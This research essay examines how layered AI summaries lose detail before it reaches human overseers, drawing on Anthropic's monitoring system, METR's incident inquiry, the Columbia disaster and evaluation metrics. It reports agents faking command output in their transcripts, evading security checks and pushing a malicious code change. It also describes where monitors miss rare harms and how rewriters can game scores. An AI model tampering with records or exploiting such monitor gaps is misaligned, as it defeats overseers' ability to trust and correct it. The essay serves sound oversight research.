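*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021) describes a way to summarize books in stages. The models were versions of GPT-3 that could take in only 2,048 tokens at a time, while the training books averaged more than 100,000 words. A program cut each book into passages, and the model summarized each passage to between a fifth and a tenth of its length. The program then joined these summaries in groups, typically of 10 to 13, and the model summarized each group. This repeated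 until one summary covered the whole book. If each pass keeps a tenth of the words, three passes reduce a 100,000-word book to 100 words.

People trained the model by writing summaries and by choosing the better of two that it had written. They compared each summary only with the model's input, which above the first layer consisted of other summaries. Each judgment would have been more than 50 times as expensive if they had read the books. But if a lower layer left out an event, the people judging the next layer could not penalize the omission, because the event was missing from their text too.

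For the final test, Wu and colleagues had two people read each of 40 popular books from 2020 in full, write their own summaries, and rate the models' summaries from 1 to 7. Just over 5 percent of the best model's summaries received a 6 and just over 15 percent a 5, but on average they were much worse than the readers' own. They also scored lower than the model's work at any single layer, because errors from every layer accumulate in the final text. Checking each layer against its own input had therefore made the whole process look better than it was.

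Some errors came from the model seeing too little at once. In a passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the main character's hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that the request is for a dance, but the model saw only the passage and wrote "her hand in marriage." Wu and colleagues also warn that details scattered through a book, such as small signs of growing resentment, may each be too minor for a chapter summary, so the summary of the whole book misses a central theme. An agent that tests the limits of its permissions a little at a time could go unnoticed in the same way.

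Because the system kept every layer, a reader could trace an isolated fact back to the passage it came from. One summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* mentions a Laura with aggressive breast cancer without explaining why she matters, but a reader could trace her to the original page. A summary by another version of the model begins with Obama's victory in 2008 and omits his childhood and his contest with Hillary Clinton. Tracing can help a reader explain or correct what a summary contains, but it has to start from something in the summary, so it would not lead a reader to these omissions.

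Wu and colleagues also tested the summaries by having another model use them to answer questions about books and film scripts. Its answers scored 18.5 for overlap with the expected wording when it had only the final summary, and 21.0 when it had the longer summaries from one layer below. The best system that worked from the original text scored 32.0, but four others with the full text scored below 19. Working without the original was therefore a large disadvantage for a strong model, though a weaker one could do better with a usable summary.

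### How Anthropic checked its summaries

Sumers and colleagues adapted Anthropic's two-layer system for monitoring computer use from earlier work on recursive summarizing. The first model's summaries record the user's intent, any real-world effects, and details such as the languages used. The second model assigns a level of harm that helps determine which reports people look at. It has no screenshots, so if the first model misread one, the second can't correct it.

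Staff compared first-layer summaries with the original interactions, some from real use and some from deliberate tests. They rated 96 percent of the summaries accurate enough to judge harm and 98 percent complete enough. These figures are far higher than the survival rates in most of the laboratory experiments, but the raters used a different standard. They passed a summary if it was "mostly" complete, which allowed minor omissions, and did not count how many details it kept. That standard is reasonable for Anthropic's purpose.

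The effect of the remaining 2 percent depends on the kind of harm. In a report on 300 interactions, about six of the underlying summaries would have serious gaps. If the user is running a click fraud that involves all 300, those gaps make no difference. But if one of the six summaries covers the user's only attempt to buy explosives, the report will miss the harm it was meant to catch.

The second layer's reports were harder to check because they contain inferences about a pattern of use. Staff checked the reports as they used them. When reviewers opened the interactions cited in a suspicious report, they also opened a random sample of the prompts. This is a sensible precaution, since a model may cite only the interactions that support its conclusion. But reports that looked harmless got no such check.

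That also limits how well Anthropic can measure the system's mistakes. Sumers and colleagues used the reviewers' judgments to calculate precision, the share of flagged cases that were real violations, and recall, the share of real violations that the system flagged. Reviewers can measure precision by opening the flagged cases, but measuring recall also requires knowing about violations in unflagged cases, which they rarely opened. Deliberate tests partly make up for this because the staff who run them know what the system should find.

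Anthropic could also have people read a random sample of interactions that no system had flagged. Sumers and colleagues argue against relying on this because it may intrude on users' privacy and there is too much traffic to review. Estimating a miss rate doesn't require reading everything, so a small sample would solve the traffic problem, but reviewers would still be reading the conversations of people who had done nothing wrong. A small sample would also probably miss very rare harms. If one user in 100,000 were attempting something dangerous, a sample of 1,000 users would have only about a 1 percent chance of including one.

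### How findings reached METR's investigators

The inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in put more steps between the transcripts and the investigators, and METR described what went wrong in unusual detail. The investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, search every transcript for one kind of behavior at a time, such as attempts to deceive people. The model wrote an explanation of each relevant entry and scored the entry's importance from 1 to 5. An analysis agent then read the highest-scoring entries and a random sample, sometimes sent other agents to examine the full transcripts, and wrote up its conclusions. The investigators read these write-ups and opened many of the transcripts themselves, though usually at passages an agent had picked out.

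The investigators ran twelve sweeps over the full set of transcripts. Three of these covered large joint projects, the structure of the agents' teams, and the evasion of security checks. For those three, the investigators did not have time to read and use much of the final analysis. The transcripts were impossible to read in full, and even the model's condensed version was too long. METR writes that the investigators had to defer to the agents "to a substantial extent."

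The results of the sweeps also depended on how the investigators defined the behavior. Some of the agents in the incident had learned to fake the results of their own commands in the transcripts. The first sweep for deception missed this. The investigators found it in follow-up work and ran a new sweep for tampering, which identified 96 transcripts with faked results. The new sweep still missed several cases they knew of, including one by the agent that had founded the message board.

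The numbers also depended on the definition used. In METR's published count, at least 20 percent of the agents showed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. Earlier estimates, which used looser criteria and included some other kinds of tampering, were around 50 percent. Without the definitions, an official's view of how common the behavior was could depend heavily on which figure they received.

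Analysis agents also made errors unrelated to definitions. One left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and nobody noticed for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the viewpoint of whichever agent it was reading about, and worried that this made the model's summaries too charitable.

Asking for a second opinion did not reliably help. After one agent wrote a misleading account of the malicious code change, the investigators had another agent review the episode. The second agent suggested that the first account may have overstated how serious the behavior was, on the grounds that other agents on the message board had approved the change. Both agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which may be why they shared a blind spot. About 5 percent of the agents in the attack also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, and the investigators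 were not confident that they would have noticed if the model had lied to them.

METR believes a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these errors. That judgment comes from people who worked closely with the output, but nobody tested it by having researchers analyze the same transcripts.

One check worked well because it started from the agents' message board, which OpenAI had stored separately from their transcripts. During their second visit, the investigators drew 100 messages at random and tried to find the agent that had written each one. Fifteen concerned the attack, and the investigators could trace only three of those to the roughly 285 transcripts they had. A more detailed search by OpenAI found six. Most of the relevant activity was therefore missing from the transcripts, and no summary of them could have shown this.

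OpenAI then supplied a much larger set. When the investigators repeated the check with 100 new messages, they could match 99 to an agent whose transcript they had, although six of those matches were less exact. They discovered the faked results while working on this larger set.

The faked results limit what anyone can learn by going back to the transcripts. About 7 percent of the transcripts contained some false entries, so a reader who opened one would have seen a command that never ran or made-up output. All the cases METR found were small, obvious tests. The agents and the people might both have missed more skillful fakes.

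### Uncertainty absorption and the loss of Columbia

Doubts were disappearing from organizations' internal reports long before language models existed. *Organizations* (March and Simon, 1958) uses the term "uncertainty absorption" for what happens when someone draws a conclusion from evidence and passes on only the conclusion. The recipient then has little basis for judging the conclusion and must mostly decide whether to trust the sender. Organizations can't avoid this altogether, because managers rely on their staff to examine evidence they can't review themselves.

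The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) documented the case of the space shuttle Columbia almost hour by hour. About 80 seconds after launch in January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank and hit the left wing. The shuttle broke up as it returned on February 1, killing its crew of seven.

During the flight, engineers from NASA and its contractors tried to work out how bad the damage was. Their software, Crater, predicted that the foam could have penetrated all the way through the tiles that shielded the wing from heat. The engineers discounted this because Crater usually overestimated damage. They had never tested that assumption on anything as large as the foam, which was about 400 times the size of the debris in the software's database. They concluded that their analysis did not show a danger to the flight, but stressed how much remained uncertain.

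The table follows that uncertainty through the morning of January 24.

| Step | What it contained | What was left of the doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers' briefing, 7:00 a.m., 40 minutes | Five damage scenarios and the limits of the analysis | Stated, but the mismatch in size was at the bottom of a slide |
| Oral summary to managers, 8:00 a.m., about 3 minutes | No burn-through expected, one case still to run | One sentence about "a lot of uncertainty," with no charts |
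| Restatement by the chair | No burn-through, so only repairs after landing | Nothing |
| Log entry, 8:59 a.m. | "appears to be no safety of flight issue" | The word "appears" |
| Official minutes | No mention of the debris | Nothing, and the subject was gone too |

The engineers titled the slide "Review of Test Data Indicates Conservatism." Edward Tufte, an expert on presenting information whose analysis the board reprinted, suggested "Review of Test Data Indicates Irrelevance of Two Models" as a better title. Both titles fit the same data, but a manager who read nothing else would have seen a warning only in Tufte's.

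Don McCormack, who gave the oral summary, passed on the uncertainty and told the meeting that a significant piece of tile could be missing. Linda Ham, the chair, asked whether that would be "a turnaround issue only," meaning repairs before the next flight, and McCormack agreed. The board noted that nobody asked for the supporting analysis or the views of engineers who disagreed. The managers took away Ham's wording, which she had formed before the discussion ended.

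The disaster had causes besides bad summaries. Managers had stopped a request for images of the wing two days before the briefing, and many of them had come to see foam strikes as a maintenance problem. The engineers' conclusion was also wrong, but it kept influencing decisions after its caveats had been lost. Because the managers had found no safety issue, a senior NASA official accepted an offer of military imagery on January 29 only as a low priority, and no images were taken.

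### What changes when models write the summaries

A monitoring system made of AI models can lose information in much the same way. Each layer receives conclusions from the one below, a length limit cuts detail as a three-minute slot did at NASA, and a category such as "no safety-of-flight issue" or a low harm rating determines whether anyone looks further. But the causes of the loss are partly different, and so are the opportunities to correct it.

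Several of the engineers kept quiet because they feared ridicule. One of them, Rodney Rocha, drafted an email warning of "potentially grave hazards" but did not send it because he did not want to bypass his superiors. A model has no career to protect, and a company can instruct it to report every doubt it finds. That removes one cause of silence, but METR's experience suggests that models have their own biases, which are harder to anticipate than a subordinate's caution.

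People can also notice when someone has misreported them. After the January 24 meeting, Ham seemed to believe that the engineers had finished their analysis. Rocha's message about the remaining case prompted McCormack to correct Ham at the next meeting, three days later. The correction didn't bring back the lost doubts, but it happened because the source of the information was still following how others interpreted it. When the source is a transcript, someone has to build in that check, for instance by having a separate model compare the summary with the transcript before the summary goes out.

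On the other hand, a stored transcript keeps everything the agent wrote, and a company can search it again at any time with new questions in mind. NASA's managers could have questioned the engineers, who were available throughout the flight, but could not replay the reasoning behind each judgment. METR's investigators returned to the transcripts repeatedly as their understanding changed, and so found the tampering that their first sweep had missed. The whole inquiry used about $400,000 of computing, which OpenAI provided free, and a person had to think of each new question.

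A model's mistakes can also spread more widely than a manager's. McCormack summarized one analysis for one meeting, and another manager might have put it differently. If a company uses a single model to summarize the activity of all its users, any habit of that model affects every report. The company may be able to find and fix such a habit more easily than it could retrain hundreds of managers. Until it does, though, reading more of the same model's reports won't reveal the problem, because they will all share it.

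### Decisions made from summaries

Anthropic's and METR's accounts do not establish whether people would have decided differently if they had read the originals. Anthropic's raters judged whether a summary was good enough for a decision about harm, but they did not compare decisions made from the summary with decisions made from the full interaction. METR gives one clear example, the malicious code change, in which reading the original changed the investigators' view, but can't say how often this would have happened with the pages they never checked.

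A reviewer's feeling that a summary was sufficient is a poor substitute for that comparison, because readers in Ghafouri and Ferrara's study trusted the heavily rewritten text more than the original but remembered less of it.

There is the least field evidence for systems with several layers. Anthropic compared the first layer with the originals and the second with reviewers' judgments, so it has no single figure for how often an important detail in an interaction reaches a person. METR reported the mistakes its investigators happened to catch, which shows what kinds of error occur but not how often. Neither organization followed known details from the raw record through every layer to the final reader, as Ghafouri and Ferrara did with their news story.

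These results also don't transfer to other professions. Anthropic's 98 percent came from staff looking for misuse of a computer tool. A hospital can't infer from it how often a model would leave an allergy out of a patient's summary, nor can a ministry infer how often one would drop an objection from the responses to a public consultation. Each would need people who know the work to decide which omissions would be serious, then compare summaries with the original records.

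The standard matters more as companies extend these systems to more serious harms. Sumers and colleagues wrote in February 2025 that Anthropic was starting to use layered summaries to look for risks from cyberattacks and from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and was working on automatic measures of summary quality. Apart from deliberate tests, the worst misuse of the computer tool they had seen until then was some advertising spam, which shows up across many interactions. A request for help with a weapon may appear only once, so a system could omit it and still score very well on average completeness.

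## How to measure the information an overseer loses

The experiments on rewriting chains disagreed partly because their measures registered different kinds of loss. The table compares five common kinds of measure.

| Measure | How it works | What it detects | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | Counts the words two texts share | Changed wording, including a lost rare term | Whether the meaning changed |
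| Embedding similarity | Compares numerical representations of two texts | A change of subject | Many lost hedges, negations and changed numbers |
| Checks of single facts | Splits the rewrite into statements and looks for each in the source | Invented or altered facts | Anything the rewrite leaves out |
| Questions answered from the rewrite | Tests whether a reader can still find chosen answers | Loss of the facts in the questions | Everything nobody asked about |
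| Survival of planted items | Puts known items in the source and looks for them afterward | Loss of those items, by kind | Other kinds of item, and the effect on decisions |

### Comparing words and meanings

Word overlap takes little compute to measure, but it can easily mislead. The sentence "The rows appear to be duplicates" has six words. A faithful paraphrase, "These records look like copies," shares none of them. "The rows are duplicates," which drops the hedge, shares three, and "The rows do not appear to be duplicates" shares all six. One common version of the overlap score ROUGE is the share of the original's words that reappear, so it would rank these three rewrites in reverse order of faithfulness. *Examining the Metrics for Document-Level Claim Extraction in Czech and Slovak* (2025) describes these failures on paraphrase and negation, and notes that embedding measures handle paraphrases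 better but have trouble with negation.

An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (Truong, Verspoor and colleagues, 2025) used an embedding model called MPNet to compare several sentences with "Global warming is real." The contradictory sentence "Global warming is a hoax" had a similarity score of 0.81, higher than the 0.78 for "There is no doubt that global warming is real," which agrees with the original.

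Truong and colleagues then trained the model to separate a sentence from its negation, and the score for the "hoax" sentence fell to 0.39. But the same training also rewarded the model for placing a sentence close to its hedged version, such as "I will go to school" and "I will probably go to school." That may be right for a search engine, but a measure of lost hedges has to distinguish them.

Counting hedge words is not enough either. Truong and colleagues cite the sentence "Further research is necessary to understand whether this is a causal relationship," which expresses a lot of doubt without any standard hedges.

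Numbers need a separate check. *FinNuE* (2025) describes one for BERTScore, a widely used embedding measure. The tester makes a small change and a large change to a figure in a sentence, then sees whether the measure rates the sentence with the smaller change as closer to the original. A measure could pass this test and still be too lenient for oversight, where a paraphrase should not change a figure at all.

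### Checking facts in both directions

Mohamed and colleagues used *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) on their translation chains. The score is the share of a text's statements that the source supports, with every statement counted equally. Min and colleagues point out that it measures precision and not recall, so a text with fewer facts can score higher. If a model shortened the incident report to "An agent deleted rows," the score would be 100 percent.

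*Beyond Precision* (2026) adds a recall score, the share of facts on a reference list that the text covers, and a version that weights the facts by importance. Suppose the reference list has ten facts from the incident report. Three of them (the escrow replica, the limited check and the fourth reviewer's suspicion) have a weight of 5, and the other seven have a weight of 1. A summary that keeps only the seven minor facts has a recall of 70 percent, but a weighted recall of 7/22, or 32 percent.

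The weights can be unreliable. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models agree on the importance of details in medical consultations. Two frontier models working without guidance scored 0.18 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. With a written rubric, two models scored 0.66. The second test used different models and more items, so the rubric may not explain the whole improvement, but an organization should still write down what makes an omission serious before anyone starts grading.

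Asking a reader questions about a rewrite can reveal omissions as well as errors. In *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Agentic System Design*, He, Narayan and colleagues (2025) had small models condense long documents so that larger models could answer questions from the shorter text. Of the errors they traced to the condensed text, 36 percent came from a wrong answer in it, 33 percent from a missing answer and 30 percent from missing details. Checking individual facts would probably catch only the wrong answers. But someone has to write the questions, and they would ask about the audit-log settings only if they already suspected that the settings mattered.

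He and colleagues also propose a measure that doesn't depend on a particular set of answers. It estimates mutual information by comparing how probable a summary is given its own source with how probable it is, on average, given each of N sources. The estimate can't exceed log N, which is about ten bits for a thousand documents. A summary reaches that ceiling once it clearly belongs to one document, so the measure can't detect what else it omits. The larger models' scores reached the ceiling, mainly on collections of very different documents. To detect a lost hedge this way, a researcher could compare two reports identical except for the hedge. The ceiling would then be one bit, and a rewriter that always dropped the hedge would score zero.

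### Three scores for chains of summaries

Acharjee and colleagues designed three scores for chains of summaries and applied them to TransTrace, their collection of such chains by people and models. A bad chain can score well on any of the three.

The Information Degradation Rate is the average of 1 minus the BERTScore between each version and the one before. It never compares a later version with the source. If neighboring versions always have a similarity of 0.9, the rate is 0.1, whether the text alternates between two wordings or moves further from the source at every pass. The rate can be even lower when the first pass does all the damage. If that pass has a similarity of 0.6 and the next nine copy its output exactly, the rate is 0.04, and each further copy lowers it. Comparing every version with the source, as Mohamed and colleagues did, avoids both problems.

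Meaning Preservation Entropy sums −p log p over all the facts, where p is the probability that a fact survived a pass, then averages the sums over the passes. Because −p log p is zero when p is 1 and approaches zero as p approaches 0, a fact that is certainly lost counts the same as one that is certainly kept. In Acharjee and colleagues' worked example, two facts have probabilities of 0.95 and 0.92 after the first pass and 0.60 and 0.30 after the second, which gives a score of about 0.40. If the second pass had definitely destroyed both facts, the score would have improved to 0.06. Summing 1 − p instead would give the expected number of lost facts. The probabilities are also doubtful, because Acharjee and colleagues take them from BERTScore, which measures similarity and not the chance that a fact survived.

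The Cascaded Hallucination Propagation Index is the average, across versions, of 1 minus the probability that the version follows logically from the source. It detects invented content but not omissions, so "An agent deleted rows" would score almost perfectly here too. Checking whether each fact in the source follows from the summary would reveal what the summary left out.

The three scores also conflict. Of the five models, Mistral Saba did best on degradation and worst on entropy, where it scored worse than people. Compound Beta did best on entropy and invented content, but worst of the models on degradation. Acharjee and colleagues checked their results by replacing the model behind BERTScore with two others, and the similarity scores correlated at 0.90 and 0.82. This shows that similar measures agree, but they could all fail to detect the same lost hedge.

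### What a particular reader can use

None of these measures depends on who is reading. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) illustrates why this matters with the example of intercepted coded messages. In Shannon's theory, the coded messages contain as much information about the enemy's plans as the decoded ones, because a reader with unlimited computing power could decode them. A real reader learns almost nothing from the messages until someone decodes them. The paper therefore defines information relative to a class of predictors, as how much the text improves the best prediction that any predictor in the class can make.

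Their version requires readers to give a probability for every possible answer. Anwar and colleagues generalize it to any kind of decision with a payoff:

usable information = max E[u(Y, d(X, Z))] − max E[u(Y, d(X))].

Here X is what the reader already has, Z is the text, and Y is the truth that the decision depends on. A decision rule d turns what the reader has into a choice, and u is the payoff from that choice. E is the average over cases, and max is the best result from any rule available to this class of readers. The usable information is the best expected payoff with the text minus the best without it. If a right answer has a payoff of 1 and a wrong one 0, usable information is the gain in accuracy.

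Anwar and colleagues use this formula to compare two readers of the same text, since a hidden message helps only the reader who can decode it. For oversight, we can adapt the formula to compare two texts for the same readers. Their paper does not include this adaptation, in which X is the overseer's background knowledge, Z is either the original record or a rewrite, and Y is whatever determines the right response, such as whether the agent acted on purpose. The class of readers might be inspectors with ten minutes per case. The loss from rewriting is the usable information in the original minus the usable information in the rewrite.

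A trial with real reviewers can only approximate usable information. The formula assumes that readers use the best rule available to them and can ignore a text that doesn't help, so usable information is never negative. But real reviewers can do worse with a text than without it, since a false statement in a summary can lead them to skip a check they would otherwise have made.

### Why a summary can beat the original

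Usable information depends on the reader, so a summary can contain more of it than the original. *Data Checklist* (2024) explains that this is consistent with the data processing inequality, because rewriting adds no new information and only makes existing information easier to use.

Suppose one passage in a 60-page record determines the right decision. Reviewers who see the passage are right 95 percent of the time, and the others are right half the time. A reviewer with ten minutes can read ten pages, which gives a one-in-six chance of finding the passage, and so is right about 58 percent of the time. If a one-page summary includes the passage 80 percent of the time, its readers will be right 86 percent of the time. But a reviewer with an hour could read the whole record and be right 95 percent of the time, so the summary is worse for that reviewer.

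He and colleagues found that condensed text sometimes helped and sometimes hurt the model reading it. On questions about patient histories, GPT-4o scored 4 percentage points higher with text condensed by the larger of their small models than it did alone. On questions about company filings, GPT-4o was 97 percent as accurate with the condensed text as it was alone.

The best evidence about people dates from 1998, when a US government evaluation called SUMMAC asked people to decide whether documents were relevant to a topic. According to Mani, House and colleagues, summaries as short as 17 percent of the full text nearly doubled the speed of these decisions with no statistically significant loss of accuracy. A related task used summaries of 10 percent. NIST's official page on the evaluation, *TIPSTER Text Summarization Evaluation Conference*, reports accuracy losses of 5 percent for the first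 task and 14 percent for the second. Neither loss was statistically significant, but 14 percent could matter a great deal in oversight.

Judging relevance is also an easier test for a summary, because rewriting usually preserves a document's subject. *Is Summary Useful or Not?* (Pu, 2023) found that summaries helped people with tasks that needed an overall judgment of a text, but were less effective for answering questions about it. An overseer checking whether an agent accessed or changed the audit log is answering this kind of question.

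Quality ratings are a poor guide to information loss. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) compares clinicians' decisions with automatic quality scores for summaries of patient cases. The scores correlated only weakly with treatment decisions, but the correlations suggest that higher-scoring summaries may obscure or play down clinically important details.

### How much of the benefit remains

Wang and colleagues needed to know how much of a user's rule still affected an agent after compaction. Their measure, effective retention, is

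ER = (c_comp − c_none)/(c_top − c_none).

In this formula, c_comp is how often the agent complies after compaction, and c_none is how often it complies with a full history that never contained the rule. The upper limit, c_top, is how often it complies when the rule comes directly after the summary. A score of 1 means that compaction did not lower compliance, and 0 means that the agent complied no more often than it would have without the rule.

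Subtracting the baseline makes a large difference. In one test, agents chose between an action that followed the rule and one that broke it. After compaction, they complied 54 percent of the time in tool-use histories, compared with 98 percent at the upper limit. An agent that picked at random would comply half the time, and with a baseline of 50 percent the effective retention would be only 9 percent. Without subtracting the baseline, more than half the effect would appear to have survived.

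Researchers need to plan the baseline in advance. Wang and colleagues could not calculate effective retention for the rules they took from real software requests, because the agents had produced their histories with the rules already in force. Deleting a rule afterward would not have removed its influence on the rest of the history.

The same calculation works for overseers. In this hypothetical case, reviewers decide whether an incident justifies suspending an agent, and half of the incidents do.

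| What reviewers read | Right decisions | Gain over no text | Share of the benefit left |
|---|---|---|---|
| No text | 50% | 0 points | 0% |
| The original | 90% | 40 points | 100% |
| One summary | 80% | 30 points | 75% |
| The third summary in a chain | 66% | 16 points | 40% |

Dividing 66 by 90 overstates how much of the original's value the third summary keeps. The result is 73 percent, but the same method would give 56 percent for a blank page, which keeps none of the value.

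The shares are less certain than the accuracies because they combine three measurements. With 200 independent decisions in each row, the 95 percent interval is about 7 points either way for the 66 percent accuracy and about 20 points either way for the 40 percent share. Reviewers also have to do much better with the original than with no text, because dividing by a small gain would make the share almost meaningless.

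Accuracy counts all errors equally, but an overseer may consider some worse than others. Suppose that two summaries each lead reviewers to make 20 wrong decisions in 100. With the first, reviewers miss 20 harmful incidents, and with the second, they suspend 20 harmless agents. If a missed incident does ten times as much harm as a needless suspension, the first summary leads to ten times as much harm. The payoff u in the formula from Anwar and colleagues can include this difference.

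### A test with planted items

No published experiment appears to have measured both the survival of known items and the decisions of human reviewers along the same chain of rewrites. An organization could do this with its own incident reports by planting four kinds of item in each report and pairing each item with a matched version that calls for a different decision.

| Kind | Planted version | Matched version | Decision that depends on it |
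|---|---|---|---|
| Rare term | "the escrow replica" | "the backup database" | Whether to tell the lawyers today |
| Hedge | "appear to be duplicates" after a check of 40 rows | "are duplicates" after a check of all 312 | Whether to check more rows |
| Dissent | One of four reviewers suspects intent | All four reviewers blame the configuration | Whether to suspend the agent |
| Instruction | "Do not restart the agent before the audit" | "The agent can restart before the audit" | Whether to allow a restart |

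For each report, the organizers would choose at random which version of each item to include, so that guessing gives the right decision half the time. The items should have similar lengths and positions and appear equally often, and each report should include an ordinary detail that matches them in these ways. Otherwise, a hedge might seem fragile only because it came late or appeared just once.

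Planting an item is easier than removing one. When Fox and colleagues tried to remove every trace of a fact from medical notes, 44 percent of the attempts failed their checks, mostly because the fact remained in some form or the note no longer read naturally. About a third of the facts appeared in more than one place.

The test needs to vary length and number of passes separately. If each pass halved the text, the effect of repetition could not be separated from the effect of length. Starting with reports of about 600 words, models could paraphrase at full length in one set of rewriting chains and summarize to 200 or 50 words in others. In every chain, the first pass would reach the target length and later passes would keep to it. Comparing the first and tenth versions at 50 words would show the effect of repetition, and comparing the first versions at 200 and 50 words would show the effect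 of length.

People who know the work should write a control set of summaries under the same instructions and length limits, including some chains of three writers. This would show whether the model does worse than people, who are the realistic alternative. The answer key should be the information the organizers planted, not the human summaries, because those can also depart from the source. Fox and colleagues audited 98 notes written by clinicians and found that all of them differed materially from the transcript of the consultation.

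To measure survival, graders would record whether each item was intact, weakened or gone. They also need to record how often the item appears when the source contained the matched version instead. Otherwise, they could mistake a hedge that the rewriter added, as in the invented hedge example, for one that survived.

To measure how rewriting affects decisions, a study would have each reviewer read the original, one of the rewrites, or only a standard heading, and then make the four choices. No reviewer should see two versions of the same report or know whether a person or a model wrote it. Some reviewers should have the few minutes the job normally allows, and others as long as they want. If the original leads to better choices only without a time limit, the rewrite has lost information that busy reviewers could not have used.

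The display should stay the same throughout, because it can affect accuracy too. *AgentGUI* (2026) reports that, in a study with eight participants, a new display of agents' work raised the share of questions people answered correctly from 80 to 93 percent. The organizers must also know the right answers independently of the record. In one session that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues observed, the participant believed an agent's log entry that it had put three items in a shopping cart, but the cart contained only two.

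Using models in place of human reviewers would be cheaper, but it could favor summaries that work less well for people. In *Decision-Oriented Text Evaluation*, Huang, Wang and Chen (2025) had three people and three models pick stocks after reading reports on the day's trading. All three models were more accurate with reports by journalists than with reports that GPT-4o wrote about companies the journalists had chosen, while all three people did better with GPT-4o's reports. The sample is tiny, and each reader chose which stocks to predict. Huang and colleagues recommend model readers because their decisions are easier to reproduce, but that doesn't help if models and people do best with different texts.

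The results should include confidence intervals, especially for high survival rates. If 18 of 20 hedges survive, the 95 percent interval runs from about 70 to 97 percent by Wilson's method, which suits small samples. If all 20 survive, the interval still extends down to about 84 percent. Items from the same report are not independent, so the analysis should resample whole reports, as Fox and colleagues did with whole consultations. The analysis of reviewers' decisions should also adjust for reviewers who judge many cases. Results for each kind of item should appear separately, because an average could hide the loss of nearly every dissent.

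### Judges that overlook omissions

A large test would probably need models to grade whether information survived, and the wording of the question matters. Fox and colleagues, whose company runs such judges in production, tested eight ways of asking a model to find faults in a medical note. The judge also scored a correct version of each note. When the faulty note contained added or altered facts, the judge scored it lower than the correct one in 79 to 94 percent of pairs, counting ties as half. For omissions, the figure was 50 to 63 percent, where 50 percent is chance. None of the eight designs was usable for finding omissions when the judge had to decide whether a single note was faulty.

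Asking the judge eight times, changing the instructions and optimizing the prompt automatically did not solve the problem. Having the model list the facts in the transcript and then check the note for each one worked better. One version of this method flagged 25 percent of the notes with omissions and 3 percent of the correct ones. Another flagged 37 percent and 6 percent, respectively, so both still missed most of the notes with omissions. The eight designs used one model with its reasoning turned off, so the best available judges would probably do better. A Gemini model given one of the same prompts found about 20 percent of the omissions with few false alarms, but it too was much better at detecting added and altered facts.

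Planting items avoids the hardest part of this task, because the organizers already know what might be missing and can ask the judge a narrow question, such as "Does this text state that someone checked only 40 rows?" People should still grade a separate sample for each kind of item, because a judge that recognizes "escrow replica" may miss that "suspects intent" has become "raised a question."

Researchers can also use that sample to correct the survival rate for the judge's errors. Suppose the judge marks 95 percent of the surviving items as present, but also 20 percent of the lost ones. If it marks half of all items as present, the corrected survival rate is (0.50 − 0.20)/(0.95 − 0.20), or 40 percent.

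The rewriter could make omissions easier to find by marking them. *AbsenceBench* (2025), which tests whether models can detect missing text, found that models did much better when a placeholder stood where the text had been. Models also did worse when fewer passages were missing. This matters for oversight because one missing sentence may be the only one that matters. A note such as "one reviewer disagreed; reasons omitted" would show both a judge and an overseer where to look, if the rewriter reliably wrote such notes.

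### Rewriters that learn the test

Once developers use a score to choose or train a rewriter, the score can improve without the summaries becoming more useful. *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?* (2024) shows that neutral phrases such as "the document discusses" can inflate automatic factuality scores, even though they don't make a summary more accurate.

Planted items have a similar weakness. A rewriter trained to keep them might learn to copy every unusual noun or any sentence containing "do not," while dropping a dissent phrased in ordinary words. It might also add hedges everywhere so that the planted ones survive. The matched versions would reveal the extra hedges, because they would appear on claims that had none in the source, but not whether the rewriter had dropped kinds of item that nobody planted.

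The organizers should keep some reports and some kinds of item away from anyone who tunes the rewriter. Fox and colleagues set aside 47 consultations before optimizing their prompts, and used them to test the results. A held-out kind of item might be a missing attachment or a change in who approved an action. If tuning improves survival for the familiar kinds but not for these, the rewriter has learned to preserve only the kinds it was tuned on. Survival on the held-out reports is the fairer estimate until developers start making choices based on it, so the organizers should replace the set from time to time.

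Some of the reports should contain nothing planted. People who know the work would read the originals, mark what could change a decision, and check whether the rewrites kept it. This is slow, but rewrites can keep planted and natural items at different rates. Wang and colleagues found that most compaction methods kept a larger share of the rules in real software requests than of the rules the researchers had inserted. In some of the real sessions, the agent had restated the rule while working, which gave the summarizer another chance to include it. A sentence planted in a finished record isn't restated in this way, so a test that uses only planted items may overstate the loss of instructions that the agent was already following.
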